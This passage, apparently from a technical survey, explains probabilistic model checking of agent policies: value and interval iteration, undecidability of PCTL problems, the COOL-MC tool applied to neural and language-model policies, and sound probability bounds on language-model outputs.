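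In theory, linear programming is the best choice because it gives exact answers in polynomial time. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that in practice it often performs worse than the other methods once a model has more than a few thousand states. The leading tools, PRISM and Storm, use value iteration and its variants by default. Even with these methods, the computer runs out of time or memory on models with more than a few million states.

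### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration starts by giving the target states the value 1 and all others the value 0. It then recalculates each state's value from the current values of its successors. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. For data loss under Policy 2, the values at W start at 0, 0.001, 0.001198, 0.001237 and 0.001245, and rise towards the true value of about 0.001247.

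For a long time, the usual rule was to stop the method when no value changed by more than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, in a single round. This rule can give a completely wrong answer.

Suppose a process stays in its current state with probability 0.999999 and moves to a goal or to a trap with probability 0.0000005 each. It eventually leaves with probability 1, and both exits are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. But in the first round, value iteration raises its estimate from 0 to only 0.0000005. This change is below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops and returns 0.0000005, which is too low by a factor of a million.

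If the "goal" is data loss, this error is dangerous because a model checker would confirm P≤0.01(F L) for an agent that loses data half the time. A stricter tolerance helps, but we can't tell how strict it has to be. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the algorithm runs for about 3.9 million rounds and stops at 0.49.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports this problem in two real tools, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP where the right answer was 0.75, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A small change in the last iteration shows that the values are changing slowly, but they can still be far from the right answer.

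Interval iteration fixes this by running two calculations at once. The first starts from 0 and stays below the true value. The second starts with every undecided state at 1 and stays above the true value. The true value therefore lies between the two results, and the algorithm stops when they are close enough. In our example, the interval after one round is from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995, so we still know almost nothing about the answer. Getting within 10⁻⁶ of it takes about 13 million rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's example needed roughly 300,000.

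They also found a faster method. It splits the probability of reaching the goal into two parts, the chance of getting there within k steps and the chance of getting there later. The second part is the chance of still being undecided after k steps, multiplied by the chance of success from the state the process is in by then. They bound this last factor using the results of the first k steps. In our example, one step is enough, because exactly half of the probability that leaves the state in that step goes to the goal, and a process that is still undecided is always in that same state. The result is 0.0000005 + 0.999999 × 0.5 = 0.5. Most models are less simple, and on their benchmarks the method reduced the running time by about 20% on average.

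Interval iteration needs one more repair when the agent can choose to do nothing. Suppose the file agent can also wait in W. The highest probability of data loss is still 0.1, but its equation becomes

x = max(0.1, 0.2x, x)

The upper calculation starts at 1 and stays there, since 1 satisfies the equation. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the agent can remain forever if it picks the right actions. The standard solution is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. This removes "wait", so the upper value falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, where it meets the lower one.

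A correct algorithm can still have an incorrect implementation. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode of one improved method contained an omission that caused a problem on only one of 78 benchmark models. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove interval iteration correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code. Their program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval still contains the true value, though rounding can widen it. The program runs about as fast as unverified tools.

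Another approach is to check the model checker's answer instead of its code. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), the model checker returns a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can verify. To prove that the file agent's risk is at most 0.15 whatever it does, the certificate assigns 0.15 to W, 1 to L, and 0 to B and D. The verifier applies the equations once. W gets max(0.1, 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.1, which is no more than 0.15, and no other value rises either. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the assigned values are then upper limits on the true ones. Lower limits on the highest probability need extra evidence that the agent makes progress towards the target. Without it, if the agent can wait in W, a certificate could assign W a false risk of 1 and still pass the check.

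### Agents with unlimited memory

Given enough time and memory, an algorithm can always determine whether a finite model satisfies a given formula. Some closely related questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

Suppose the file agent can keep notes of unlimited length. For any computer program, we can build an agent that simulates the program in its notes, one step at a time, and deletes the files without a backup if the program halts. EF L is true of this agent exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided EF L for all such agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

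A search through longer and longer paths will eventually find a loss if one is possible, but otherwise it never ends, so it can't show that a loss is impossible. We can still prove things about a particular agent despite this result. For instance, we can prove that an agent with no tool that can delete files won't delete any, whatever its notes contain.

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but they can still have too many possible states to check in practice. A kilobyte of notes can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and a language-model agent that writes files and reads them back later has far more memory than that.

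### Can any system satisfy the formula?

Before training an agent to meet a specification, we might want to check that the specification doesn't contradict itself. This means checking that the formula is satisfiable, i.e. that some system makes it true. Satisfiability is decidable for CTL, because every satisfiable formula is true in some model whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length. An algorithm therefore only has to check models up to that size.

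PCTL has no such limit, and some of its formulas are true only in infinite chains. One example is

P>0(G(¬e ∧ P>0(F e)))

If e means that the to-do list is empty, the formula means that the list has a positive chance of never becoming empty even though it always could. The formula holds for the random walk in the previous section, where the list grows with probability ¾. It cannot hold for a finite chain, because in a finite chain an event that always remains possible almost surely happens.

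Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula is true in some finite chain. The title also covers infinite chains, but they later described that case as unresolved until their 2025 paper, *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, settled it. The problem remains undecidable even if the formulas use only the path operators F and G.

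Both proofs use counter machines, which are simple programs that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. These operations are enough to simulate any computer program, so questions about what a counter machine will eventually do are undecidable as well. For each machine, Chodil and Kučera construct a PCTL formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine has a certain kind of endless run.

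A formula has finitely many labels, but a counter can become arbitrarily large, so the chain's probabilities encode the counter's value. A fixed pair of probabilities stands for zero, and a fixed rule turns the pair for n into the pair for n + 1. The formula must force each stage of the chain to have the right pair for the machine's next step.

A PCTL formula can constrain only the average of the successor states' probabilities. If we replace one successor state with several whose probabilities have the same average, the formula's truth value doesn't change, but possibly none of the new states represents the right number. Chodil and Kučera prevented this by choosing the pairs of probabilities that represent numbers so that each pair is a corner of a convex shape, and by adding conditions that keep all the new states' pairs inside that shape. A corner is never the average of other points in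 the shape, so every replacement state must have the correct pair.

For infinite chains, even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't solve this one. PCTL also has no complete set of proof rules. If it did, a computer could list all the proofs and eventually find one for every formula that is true in all chains.

We can still check a PCTL formula on a given finite chain. Satisfiability also becomes decidable if we fix the number of states, because the unknown transition probabilities are finitely many numbers that must satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities. We can try one state, then two, and so on. This search finds a finite chain that satisfies the formula if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

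### Can any policy satisfy the formula?

A developer usually has an environment and wants a policy for it. In an MDP, finding the policy that makes a single outcome most likely is easy. But *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera, 2006) proved that whether any policy satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is undecidable, even if the MDP is finite.

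The environment has finitely many states, but the policy may remember its whole history, and the proof uses this memory as a counter. Roughly, a policy can represent the number n by taking a coin-tossing action exactly n times, which makes the chance of all heads 1/2ⁿ. A formula can then force the policy to choose the right n at the next stage by requiring a total probability to equal a given number exactly. The policy has to simulate a counter machine to satisfy the formula, so a method for finding such policies would also solve undecidable problems about counter machines.

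PRISM and similar tools accept PCTL formulas for MDPs, but they check each probability operator separately over all policies, without finding one policy that satisfies the whole formula. This matters because, as we saw with the file agent, different policies may meet each of two requirements even when no single policy can meet both.

The problem becomes decidable again if the formula uses only qualitative bounds, such as "with probability 1", as Chodil and Kučera note in their survey of earlier work. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) considers games against an opponent in which the agent must reach some targets with probability 1 and others with probability above zero. Deciding whether the agent has a strategy that does this is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

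### Agents that can't see the state

Suppose the file agent never finds out whether a backup has worked. It has only a belief, which is a probability for each state. After n attempts, it assigns probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ to a backup existing. Even this small model produces infinitely many beliefs, so the agent can no longer look up its action in a finite table of states.

A model of this kind is a partially observed MDP. In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that if plans have no time limit, no algorithm can decide whether such a model has a plan that succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

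They showed this even for agents that observe nothing, whose plans are just sequences of actions. The basic idea is that the actions spell out the run of a counter machine, with each counter value n written as n repetitions of the same action. The environment then has to check that each value follows correctly from the one before. It can't count because it has only finitely many states, but it can toss coins for every repetition and compare the results, which gives a slight advantage to plans in which the numbers match. If the plan spells out the run many times, the advantage adds up. A plan with a high probability of success then exists exactly when the machine halts.

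This limits our ability to find a good policy or to know that none exists. We can still check a policy with finite memory, because it gives an ordinary finite Markov chain regardless of what the agent can see.

### What stays decidable

We can often avoid these results by limiting the agent's memory. If a policy may use at most ten memory modes, for example, the unknowns are the finitely many probabilities with which it acts and changes mode. A PCTL formula then becomes a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, and an algorithm can decide whether they have a solution. The limit has to be a specific number, because if we allow any finite amount of memory, we are back to trying one mode, then two, and so on, without knowing when to stop.

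A time limit also works. In a finite model, the agent can have only finitely many histories within 50 steps, so a 50-step policy is a finite table, even if the agent sees nothing. The table's size may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

When the agent can see the state and has only one target to reach or avoid, the problem is decidable without extra restrictions, because one of the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies is always optimal. With several targets, the agent may have to remember which ones it has already reached. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that the agent may also need to act at random to balance the targets. One bit of memory per target is enough, so the problem remains decidable.

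Verification is sometimes possible even when there are infinitely many states. Hofmann and Claßen describe results for Golog, a programming language for agents whose world may contain an unlimited number of objects. CTL properties of Golog programs are decidable if, for example, each action changes only the objects it names and the logic that describes the world is restricted in certain ways. An algorithm can then group the infinitely many situations into finitely many classes and run the usual search on those classes.

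## Can a trained policy be checked exactly?

The algorithms in the previous section need a complete Markov chain, and a trained policy isn't given as one. Its choices depend on the weights of a neural network, which may number in the billions. But we can run the network on any state and see what it would do there. If the environment is small enough, we can build the whole chain this way, one state at a time.

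### One query per state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present an open-source tool that does this. The user supplies a trained policy, a property and an MDP of the environment in the modelling language PRISM. The tool then builds the induced chain incrementally:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the policy on that state to get its action.
3. Add the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities from the MDP.
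4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no more appear.
5. Pass the finished chain to the model checker Storm.

For Policy 1, the file agent that always waits for a backup, the tool starts in W, where the policy returns "back up", and adds B. In B the policy returns "delete", so the tool adds D, which leads only to itself. The finished chain has three states and excludes L, because the policy never takes an action that leads there.

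The number of queries depends on how many states the policy can reach, not on the size of the network, though each query may take longer with a larger network. Methods that analyse the network's own arithmetic scale much worse. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods that turn the network into a set of constraints and search a region of inputs for one that produces a bad action. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. However, these methods can cover a continuous range of inputs, such as every sensor reading within some margin of error, whereas COOL-MC covers only the states it lists. Most of them check only a single decision, rather than a whole run.

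COOL-MC is limited by the number of reachable states. Gross and colleagues tested it on a game in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent and obstacles can be in 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations of positions, and the chain had exactly that many states. Storm ran out of memory on the unrestricted MDP, which had about 119 million transitions, but could handle the chain, which had 29 million transitions. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had almost three million states, and the check failed on their 8 GB laptop.

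In that game, the policy removed most of the transitions but hardly any states. The reduction was much larger in another test, where a taxi had to carry passengers without running out of fuel. There, the policy reached only 252 of the environment's 8,576 states.

### Greedy and sampled versions of the same policy

The 2022 tool treated a random policy as if it always took its most probable action, which can make a risky policy look safe, as Policy 2 showed. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how to check the random policy itself. The method reads the probability of every action in step 2 and follows every action with nonzero probability in step 3, so the chain for Policy 2 now includes L. It then weights each transition by the action probabilities, using the same formula we used for induced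 chains.

Gross and Spieker trained neural policies in three simplified games and compared three models of each. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Crazy Climber, a climber dodges falling objects. Avoidance is a smaller version of the obstacle game. The table gives each probability with the number of states in brackets. The last column has no policy, so its probabilities are the highest any policy could produce.

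| Event | Greedy policy | Sampled policy | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123) | 0.7 (496) | 1.0 (496) |
| Freeway: goes back to the start | 1.0 (21) | 1.0 (272) | 1.0 (272) |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 0.0 (8,192) | 1.0 (40,960) | 1.0 (40,960) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625) | 0.84 (15,625) | 1.0 (15,625) |

In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it acts greedily and is certain to collide eventually if it samples. A developer who checked the greedy version and deployed the sampled one would wrongly expect no collisions. In the other three rows the two versions agree to the precision given, but we can't tell from the greedy result alone whether they will agree.

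The query has no deadline, so even a tiny risk at each step can add up to certainty, as it did for Policy 2 over endlessly many batches. The 1.0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the climber is careless. We would have learned more about how good the policy is from a query with a time limit.

In every row, the sampled policy reached exactly as many states as are reachable without any policy. This is expected, because a softmax policy gives every available action some probability. Building only the reachable part therefore saved no states for these policies, and it added time because the tool had to query the network in each state. Crazy Climber took 1,313 seconds with the sampled policy, or about 32 milliseconds per state, and 146 seconds with the greedy one. Storm handled the unrestricted model in 0.4 seconds.

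Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found the same pattern when he compared ordinary neural policies with policies that run on simulated quantum circuits. In all four comparisons, the two chains had the same number of states and transitions, for the same reason. In Freeway, both had 496 states and 2,080 transitions, but the ordinary policy crossed the road with probability 0.7 and the quantum one with 0.62. Gross could check the quantum policies exactly because he calculated their action probabilities from the circuit's equations. On a real quantum computer, one has to estimate these probabilities from repeated measurements, and hardware noise may change them in ways nobody has modelled.

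### Language models on a frozen lake

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, from October 2025, replaces the trained network with a language model. For each state, a program prompts the model with a description of the situation and a request for one action. A second program extracts the action from the model's answer, or substitutes a default if the answer is unusable. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

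The researchers could not check the models as random policies because Ollama, the software that ran them, did not provide the next-token probabilities needed to weight the actions. They fixed the random seeds instead. Their results therefore hold for one combination of model, seed, prompt wording and answer parser, and the same model may be a different policy with another seed.

In Frozen Lake, an agent starts in one corner of a 4 × 4 grid and has to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise sideways. Of the five small models tested, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, four fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0.

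Mistral gets this apparently perfect score without ever reaching the frisbee. The frisbee is six moves from the start, so a run that gets there passes through at least seven cells, but Mistral's chain has only four states. On this map, the only policy that stays out of the water within four cells is to answer "up" everywhere in the top row. The edge of the grid blocks the move, but the ice sometimes carries the agent one cell to the left or right, so the agent slides back and forth along the edge forever.

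Mistral is like the file agent that never loses data because it never does anything. To rule out such policies, we also have to check the probability of reaching the frisbee. The highest probability any policy can achieve is 0.822, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. The trained network's 0.18 is therefore probably close to the unavoidable risk of trying to reach the frisbee.

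The models did little better in the other two games. In the taxi game, their only instruction was to reach a petrol station, and three of the five were certain to run out of fuel. In a stock-trading game, the probability of bankruptcy was 0.15 for one model and 0 for three, though again, a model can avoid bankruptcy without making any money.

The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons in writing before it answers, was by far the slowest to check. Checking it on the 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours, while the other four models took less than 15 seconds each. In the stock-trading game, checking DeepSeek-R1 reached the five-hour time limit.

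These models were small even for 2025, so we can infer almost nothing about current models from their scores. The study is more useful as a demonstration that one can check a language model this way.

### Platelets, bridges and sepsis

Games are convenient because their rules are already fixed. In 2026, Gross applied the tool to models of practical problems, where each trained policy always took the same action in a given state.

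One of them concerns blood platelets, which expire after about five days, so a blood bank can waste some by ordering too many or run out by ordering too few. Gross (2026), in a paper also titled *COOL-MC*, modelled the stock by age, the day of the week and the pending order. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand. Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the trained policy runs out of platelets with probability 2.9% and fills its storage completely with probability 1.1%. The policy reaches only 5,209 of the environment's 1,684,220 states. This reduction depends on the policy being deterministic, and a version that sampled its orders might reach far more states.

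We can use the chain to answer questions that would be difficult to answer by simulation. For example, Gross computed a 1.5% probability that the stock stays at five units or more until a single day's demand empties it, so about half of all shortages come without a warning period of low stock. He also found that the policy takes about 400 million steps on average to place its first order of 19 units, so a simulation of ordinary length would almost certainly not include one.

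This model was still small enough for Storm to check without a policy. The lowest achievable probability of running out is about 3 in 10 billion, far below the trained policy's 2.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the policy learned to balance shortages against waste, while the minimum ignores waste.

In a third paper, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) considered three bridges that share a maintenance budget. Under the trained policy, at least one bridge fails within 20 years with probability 3.55%, although a different policy could reduce this to zero. The chain had 27,856 of the full model's 156,579 states. Gross warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so 3.55% is not an estimate for any real bridges. The comparisons between versions of the policy may be more useful. When he gave the policy a rough three-level rating of the first bridge instead of the usual ten-point one and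 rebuilt the chain, the failure probability barely changed. So in this model, precise inspections of that bridge add almost nothing to safety under this policy.

A policy can also get the best possible result for a questionable reason. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy that chooses drug and fluid doses, in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model, but that probability alone could not show which inputs influenced its decisions. When Gross tested this, he found that the policy relied mostly on the doses it had already given and much less on the patient's changing condition. He suggests that it may have learned a rule of thumb that fails for patients unlike those in the data.

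### Language models that write the policy

The weight-space programming study, published in November 2026, uses a language model to write the policy rather than to choose actions. The model reads the PRISM code and the property, then writes out all the weights of a small neural network as plain numbers. This network serves as the policy without any training.

This is possible because small networks can represent simple rules exactly. Many networks use the function relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If a taxi's fuel level is a whole number, then

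relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

equals 1 when the fuel is at least 4 and 0 when it is lower. If g₁ and g₂ are two such yes-or-no values, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A language model that has worked out a plan in words can build it from pieces like these.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each wrote policies for Frozen Lake, a two-passenger taxi task and a stock-trading game, three times per game. On the first attempt, before any feedback from Storm, all 18 runs reached the highest probability that any policy can achieve, which was 0.822 on the lake and 1 in the other two games. The small models of 2025 did badly on the same kind of tasks, but they had to pick each move separately without seeing the environment's code, which made it easier to fail. The games are also public, so the 2026 models may have seen them in training.

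A harder requirement showed why the check is still necessary. The taxi now had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

In one run, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then received a list of the states where its network had chosen badly and rewrote the weights. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one more round.

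Accuracy can be this misleading because it counts every state equally, including those the policy never visits. A network that chooses wrong actions in most states can still perform perfectly if no run reaches them, and a single wrong action is enough to ruin every run if it occurs in a state that every run must pass through.

Even a perfect result applies only to the property that was checked. All six networks for the original taxi task completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third passenger, four of them also completed that job with probability 1, and the other two never completed it.

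### What the method needs

COOL-MC and its successors give exact answers only under certain conditions.

Exact checking requires a known, finite environment, with every state, action and probability written down in advance. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that the search for new states may never end if a state contains a counter or a list that can grow without limit, so their software stops at a maximum number of states. Nobody has such a model for an agent that browses the web.

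The tool needs discrete actions because it follows each possible action separately. If a steering angle can take any value, the engineer has to replace it with a limited set of angles, and the result then applies to an agent that uses only those angles.

**The policy must have no memory outside the state.** The tool queries the policy once per state, so the policy's answer must not depend on how the agent reached that state. We could include the memory in the state, as we did for the agent that gives up after three failed backups. But a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, stores it as a long list of numbers that rarely repeats exactly. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2026)* argues that computing exactly which memory contents can occur is infeasible, and instead estimates the probability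 of bad behaviour by sampling.

**Repeatable outputs.** The policy must return the same action, or the same action probabilities, whenever it gets the same state. A policy that acts at random can therefore qualify if the tool can read its probabilities. A language model behind a cloud service may not meet this condition even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely token, because the service does not guarantee identical results. Weight-space programming avoids the problem because the network that the language model writes stays fixed, even if the model's own answers vary.

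The result is exact in the sense that it accounts for every run of the model, including the rare ones. It can still contain a small numerical error, so the weight-space study set its thresholds 0.0001 below the optimum.

Most language-model agents in everyday use fail several of these conditions because they remember the conversation, act in unmodelled environments and sample their output. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found none that had checked such agents' plans against PCTL properties with a tool like PRISM. They suggest estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs and checking it, though the result would be exact only for the estimated chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs (2025)* instead treats text generation as a Markov chain.

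## What can be proved when the states are too many to list?

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token texts, so nobody can build the full Markov chain of a language model's output, even for a very short answer. A robot whose position is a real number has infinitely many states. We can still prove properties of such systems, but the proofs usually give bounds on a probability instead of its exact value.

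### Exploring the likely branches

Policy 2 deletes without a backup only one time in a hundred. Suppose we don't follow that branch and send its probability to a single new state U, for "unexplored". From W, the agent now moves to B with probability 0.792, stays in W with probability 0.198 and goes to U with probability 0.01.

The explored part contains no data loss, so the probability of loss that we have found is 0. Let u be the probability of ending up in U:

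u = 0.198u + 0.01, so u = 0.01/0.802 ≈ 0.0125

At best, nothing beyond U leads to a loss, and at worst everything does. The true probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.0125. We know from the full chain that it is 0.00125. In general,

probability found ≤ true probability ≤ probability found + unexplored probability

If the interval is too wide, we can explore further. Here one more step is enough, because a rash deletion leads to D nine times in ten and to L otherwise, which leaves nothing unexplored.

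If a partial model contains a path to L, it proves that the agent can reach L (EF L). But it can't prove that the agent never reaches L (AG ¬L) while the agent can still reach U, the set of unexplored states.

An algorithm can find the important branches by simulation. The algorithm in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) looks for the highest probability that any policy can achieve. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on this probability for every state and action it has encountered. It simulates a run, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, then updates the bounds backward along the run. Actions with low upper bounds can't affect the maximum, so the algorithm may never build the states behind them. In an extended version of the paper, Brázdil and colleagues report that for some models the bounds become tight after the algorithm has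 built only a small fraction of the states.

In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) look for one set of states that is useful for many questions about a model. Their ε-core is a set that the system leaves with probability below ε, whatever the policy. In their example, an aeroplane's computer suffers a dangerous bit flip with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. The recovery procedure has many states, but we can leave them out and assume that every such bit flip causes a crash, which changes the answer by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

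Cores are less helpful for systems that keep running. In the repeating model, where D leads back to W for the next batch of files, each task sends about 1.25% of the remaining probability to U, so after 100 tasks U holds 71% of the total probability. The bounds on the chance of a loss are then 0 and 0.71, while the actual chance is 0.12. With no limit on the number of tasks, the upper bound is 1. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that if a system can keep moving among all its states forever, its only core is the whole system. For such systems, they define a core for a fixed number of steps.

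### Text from a language model

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* applies partial exploration to text with a tool called LLMCHECKER. Starting from a given opening, the tool reads the model's next-token probabilities and keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a "rest" state, where the branch ends. The tool repeats this after each kept token, up to a length of L tokens, and then passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. A scoring function turns each text into a number for use in PCTL formulas.

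One test, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, measured how likely the five tokens after "The player won because" were to lean towards male or female words.

| Model | States (larger of two chains) | Male-leaning | Female-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-2B | 17,332 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct-7B | 30,141 | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama-2-7b | 189,482 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
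| Mistral-7B | 260,351 | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

For Mistral-7B, writing out the chain took more than six hours, and Storm needed about seven more for each query.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* concludes that the last four models in the table have a male bias. This is true of the texts the tool explored. But if the tool keeps exactly 80% of the probability at each of five tokens, it explores only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the total and leaves 67% unexplored. The unexplored share is smaller if the kept tokens' combined probability exceeds 80%, and larger if 15 tokens aren't enough to reach it.

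The small numbers in the table are therefore lower bounds. Mistral-7B produces male-leaning text with probability at least 0.0365, but the settings alone don't rule out a probability of 0.7. They also allow almost 0.7 for female-leaning text, so they don't prove which is more likely. A result of 0.0000 doesn't show that the model never produces the kind of text being measured.

A lower bound is more informative when it is large. In another test, the models continued the opening words of *Lolita*, with α = 0.9 and k = 5. Gemma-7B produced a close match to the original with probability at least 0.33, which is evidence that it has memorised the passage. For Gemma-2B the lower bound was 0.06, but 41% or more of its output could be unexplored, so we can't be certain that it copies less than Gemma-7B.

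The threshold has to rise quickly with the length of the text. To leave at most 1% of the probability unexplored, we have to keep 99.8% of it at each token for five tokens, and 99.97% for 32. The readability test used a threshold of only 60% over ten tokens, so over 99% of the probability might have been unexplored.

### Bounds from both sides

A fixed threshold per token wastes effort because it treats a continuation of a very unlikely text the same as a continuation of a likely one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead always extends the most probable unfinished text. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text at a time can resolve all texts above a given probability with fewer calls to the model. After every step, the verifier reports a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between them equals the unresolved probability.

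The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks concerning leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, many with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. Responses were at most 16 tokens long for the email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks. A prompt was classed as risky if the model provably had more than a 10% chance of a bad response, safe if it provably had at most a 10% chance, and open if the bounds proved neither.

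Even wide bounds can be enough to class a prompt as risky or safe. For toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B, the average chance of an acceptable response was bounded between 0.022 and 0.237. The verifier classed 279 of the 300 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 open. A verifier that drew random responses with the same budget classed only 34 as risky. Insecure code was harder to classify, with 120 to 161 prompts left open, depending on the model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes for either task.

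Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses more directly, using the model's internal activations to guess which branches are likely to become harmful. A bad guess slows the search but can't make the result wrong, because they add up only the probabilities of harmful texts they have found. They often proved a very small but positive probability of harm where random sampling had found nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues note that a lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

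The texts that reasoning models write before they answer are far too long to explore in this way, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled some of them and computed bounds for the answer that followed each one. In the code task, they looked at reasoning that contained an acceptable draft of the code. For 22% of these texts from one model and 49% from another, the final answer still provably had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, which someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

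All these methods need the next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The bounds also hold only for a particular prompt, temperature and maximum length, and for the program or classifier that decides what counts as bad.

### Merging states

If no small set of branches carries most of the probability, we can try abstraction, which merges states into blocks and checks the smaller model. An arrow between two blocks can then mean two things:

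- There is a may transition from block X to block Y if at least one state in X has an arrow into Y.
- There is a must transition from X to Y if every state in X has an arrow into Y.

Suppose we merge W and B into a block P, for "files still present". Under Policy 1, the may transitions from P lead back to P and to D. None leads to L, so the agent can't lose data.

This works because may transitions give an over-approximation, which contains every real path and possibly some extra ones. If no path of may transitions reaches L, no real path does either. The same argument covers every CTL formula that uses only A operators and applies "not" only to labels, as long as all states in a block have the same labels.

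May transitions can't prove EF because of the extra paths. In the broken backup service, an agent that starts in W never reaches D, because the only arrow from W leads back to W. But B still has an arrow to D, so there is a may transition from P to D, and EF D seems to be true. The abstract path starts in W and leaves P from B, which no real run can do.

Must transitions don't have this problem. A must transition from P to D means that the agent can reach D from every state in P. Policy 2 has one, because the agent sometimes deletes directly from W and always deletes from B. This transition proves EF D.

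But must transitions can miss real possibilities. Under Policy 1, W has no direct arrow to D, so there is no must transition from P to D, although the agent can finish. Policy 1 and the broken service have the same may and must transitions between these blocks, but EF D is true of Policy 1 and false of the broken service, so we have to split P again to tell them apart.

Checking a formula such as AG EF D requires may transitions for AG and must transitions for EF. Many tools support only the A operators. In *Branching-time reasoning for programs*, Cook, Koskinen and Vardi (2011) describe a prover for C programs that accepts A operators but not E operators. They tried it on code from the PostgreSQL database, the Apache web server and the Windows kernel. They write that E operators would also be possible, but that the underlying program analysis tools would have to use may and must transitions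 in the right places.

One of their examples is a program that takes a lock, chooses an arbitrary whole number n, counts down to zero and releases the lock. They want to prove that whenever the program holds the lock, it eventually releases it. Since n can be any whole number, there are infinitely many states. But the proof only needs the fact that n drops by one on each pass and the countdown stops at zero. A quantity like n, which must keep falling and can't do so forever, is called a ranking function.

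### Intervals for neural policies

In a probabilistic model, merging states raises another problem, because the states in a block may have different probabilities. Suppose a neural version of Policy 2 also sees how full the disk is, and its chance of deleting without a backup varies from 0.005 to 0.02. If we merge all these states, we know only that the chance is somewhere in this range. The result is an interval MDP, the kind of uncertain MDP in which each transition has a range of probabilities. In the worst case, the policy deletes with probability 0.02 every time, and the risk of data loss is

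0.1 × 0.02 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0025

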